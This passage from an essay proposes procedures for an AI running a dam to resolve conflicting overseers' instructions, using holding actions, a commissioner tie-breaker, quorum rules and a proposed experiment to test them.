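| Time | Honest objection: lake in millions of cubic metres | Playing for time: lake in millions of cubic metres |
|---|---|---|
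| Monday 18:00 | 90.0; holding action starts | 90.0; holding action starts |
| Tuesday 15:00 | 88.5; overseers agree on 84 | 88.5; utility asks for more time |
| Tuesday 22:00 | 87.9 | 88.0; commissioner takes over |
| Wednesday 08:00 | 87.0 | 88.0; commissioner orders 80 |
| Thursday 18:00 | 84.0 | 80.0 |

The blocker gets less water than it could have gotten by bargaining. If the commissioner had also failed to act, the default would have produced the same final level.

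Stalling still does some harm. If the overseers had agreed on 80 million at 15:00 on Tuesday, a flow of 46 cubic metres a second would have been enough. The commissioner's decision requires 65, and the default would have required 74. The faster flow hurts the fish, so the utility could still threaten the regulator with delay. An earlier cut-off would weaken that threat, but it would also give honest overseers less time to talk.

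### Easy to stop, hard to start

For irreversible actions, the overseers could require everyone's agreement to start an action but let any one of them stop it. The two-person rule for nuclear missiles works in a similar way.

Computer systems use the same arrangement to protect shared files. *Weighted Voting for Replicated Data* (Gifford, 1979) gives each copy of a file some votes and requires a *quorum*, or minimum number of votes, to read or write it. If the read and write quorums add up to more than the total number of votes, every group that can read overlaps every group that can write, so a reader always finds a current copy. In one of Gifford's examples, reading needs any one of three copies, but writing needs all three. If each copy is unavailable 1% of the time, reading fails about once in a million attempts and writing fails about 3% of the time.

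If the dam's overseers were equally hard to reach, the AI would almost always find someone able to stop an action, but 3% of the time it would be unable to start one. The overlap also means that nobody can start an action without the consent of someone who could have stopped it. If there are five overseers, and it takes two to stop an action and four to start one, the overlap remains (2 + 4 is more than 5) and a single stolen account can't stop the work.

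*SARC* similarly requires everyone's authority by default, and designers must state where one person's authority is enough. At the dam, the asymmetric rule suits permanent changes that can wait, such as removing a safety limit or changing the tie-breaker, but not the release before a storm. Overseers also need to agree beforehand on what counts as starting an action. Otherwise the utility could describe leaving a gate open as a new action that needs its consent.

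### Where the procedure still fails

The procedure depends on everyone accepting the tie-breaker. If the utility claims that the commissioner's term expired in June, the AI takes a side whether it obeys the commissioner or goes straight to the default. Clear records can prevent some of these disputes. In *The Raft Consensus Algorithm* (2016), a set of slides on keeping computers in agreement, each elected leader serves a numbered term, and computers reject requests from an earlier term. The gate controller could likewise reject orders from a commissioner whose term has expired. Numbering the terms doesn't help if two governments each appoint a commissioner and keep their own register.

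A deadline can also be wrong. If the storm comes 12 hours early and nobody notices until noon on Wednesday, opening the gates fully will lower the lake only to about 81.5 million by Thursday morning. The AI could bring the deadline forward whenever the forecast changes, but then it could also cut short a discussion that was moving away from the default. It would be safer to tie the deadline to the weather service's published forecast and notify everyone of each change.

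The tie-breaker may also face a backlog, as Waymo's staff did. Suppose a commissioner needs two hours on average to settle a dispute. Under the standard queueing assumptions that *SARC* uses, a new case waits two hours on average if disputes fill half the commissioner's time, and 18 hours if they fill nine-tenths. The dam's licence allows the commissioner only 14 hours, so in a large storm most disputes could end in the default.

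Some conflicts have no safe holding action because both options are irreversible. If the river held the last spawning fish of a species, releasing a lot of water might wipe out the species, while holding it back might drown people in the town. The procedure can provide time, a decision-maker and a record, but it can't prevent the loss. At Überlingen, there wasn't even time for a human to break the tie.

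### How to test it

An experiment could put groups of four people, three overseers and a commissioner, in charge of a simulated dam. Each overseer would earn money for a different result, such as a full lake, a dry town or surviving eggs. Experimenters would randomly assign each group an AI that halts until everyone agrees, one that immediately follows a fixed ranking, or one that uses the combined procedure. All three AIs should use the same model and information.

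The experimenters should vary whether the overseers have minutes, hours or days, and whether the contested action or the delay is harder to reverse. In some games, they would secretly pay one player to stall, take over one overseer's account or make the commissioner unavailable. They could also run versions without the holding action or the default to find out how much each contributes.

*MPAC* reports a test in which three agents reviewed linked pieces of code in 27 seconds with the protocol and 132 seconds without it. The time lost to coordination fell from 69 seconds to 3, while the time spent on decisions fell only from 63 to 57. Recording the two separately would show whether a procedure shortens the time overseers spend deciding or only the time they spend waiting. However, some of the gain came from working in parallel, because the agents without the protocol had to work one after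 another. The test was also run only once, so it can't show how much the results vary.

The dam experiment should also measure:

- the harm from wrongful actions and from wrongful stops, counted separately
- how much blockers gain, and who pays for it
- how often the AI detects a conflict and reports it to every overseer
- how often someone gets around the procedure
- whether the losing overseers would accept the same rule again

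Disasters are the hardest outcome to measure because they are rare. If the town floods in 2% of games under one procedure and 1% under another, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level requires about 2,300 games per procedure. AI systems standing in for people could play most of these games, and a few hundred games with people would test whether the AI systems bargain realistically.

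The main alternative to the combined procedure is the ranking when time is short and halting when delay does little harm. If the combined procedure causes at least as much total harm as the better alternative in each setting, its extra steps aren't worth having. It would also fail if overseers learned to stall until the default took effect whenever the default suited them. Players might discover this tactic only after several games together.
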